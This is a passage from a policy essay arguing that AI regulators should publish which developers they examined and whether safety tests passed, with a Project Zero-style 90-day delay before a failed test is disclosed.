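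The public also needs enough information to judge the regulator. All three state laws exempt incident reports from public records requests. Officials will instead produce anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because there are perhaps a dozen developers, officials may have to leave out most of the useful details to avoid identifying companies. If officials received a report of a serious failure and did nothing, a citizen reading the summary would be unlikely to notice.

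A regulator could keep its evidence confidential, including alert thresholds, logs and interviews, but publish which developer it examined, what it tested and whether the developer passed. American bank regulators did something like this in 2016, when they published their letters to banks about the banks' living wills.

The timing of publication can also be a compromise. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in other companies' software, normally gives a company 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details. An AI regulator could likewise publish a failed test once the developer has corrected the fault, or after 90 days if it has not. Customers would learn that the automatic stop had failed and how long the repair took, without learning how to disable the stop.
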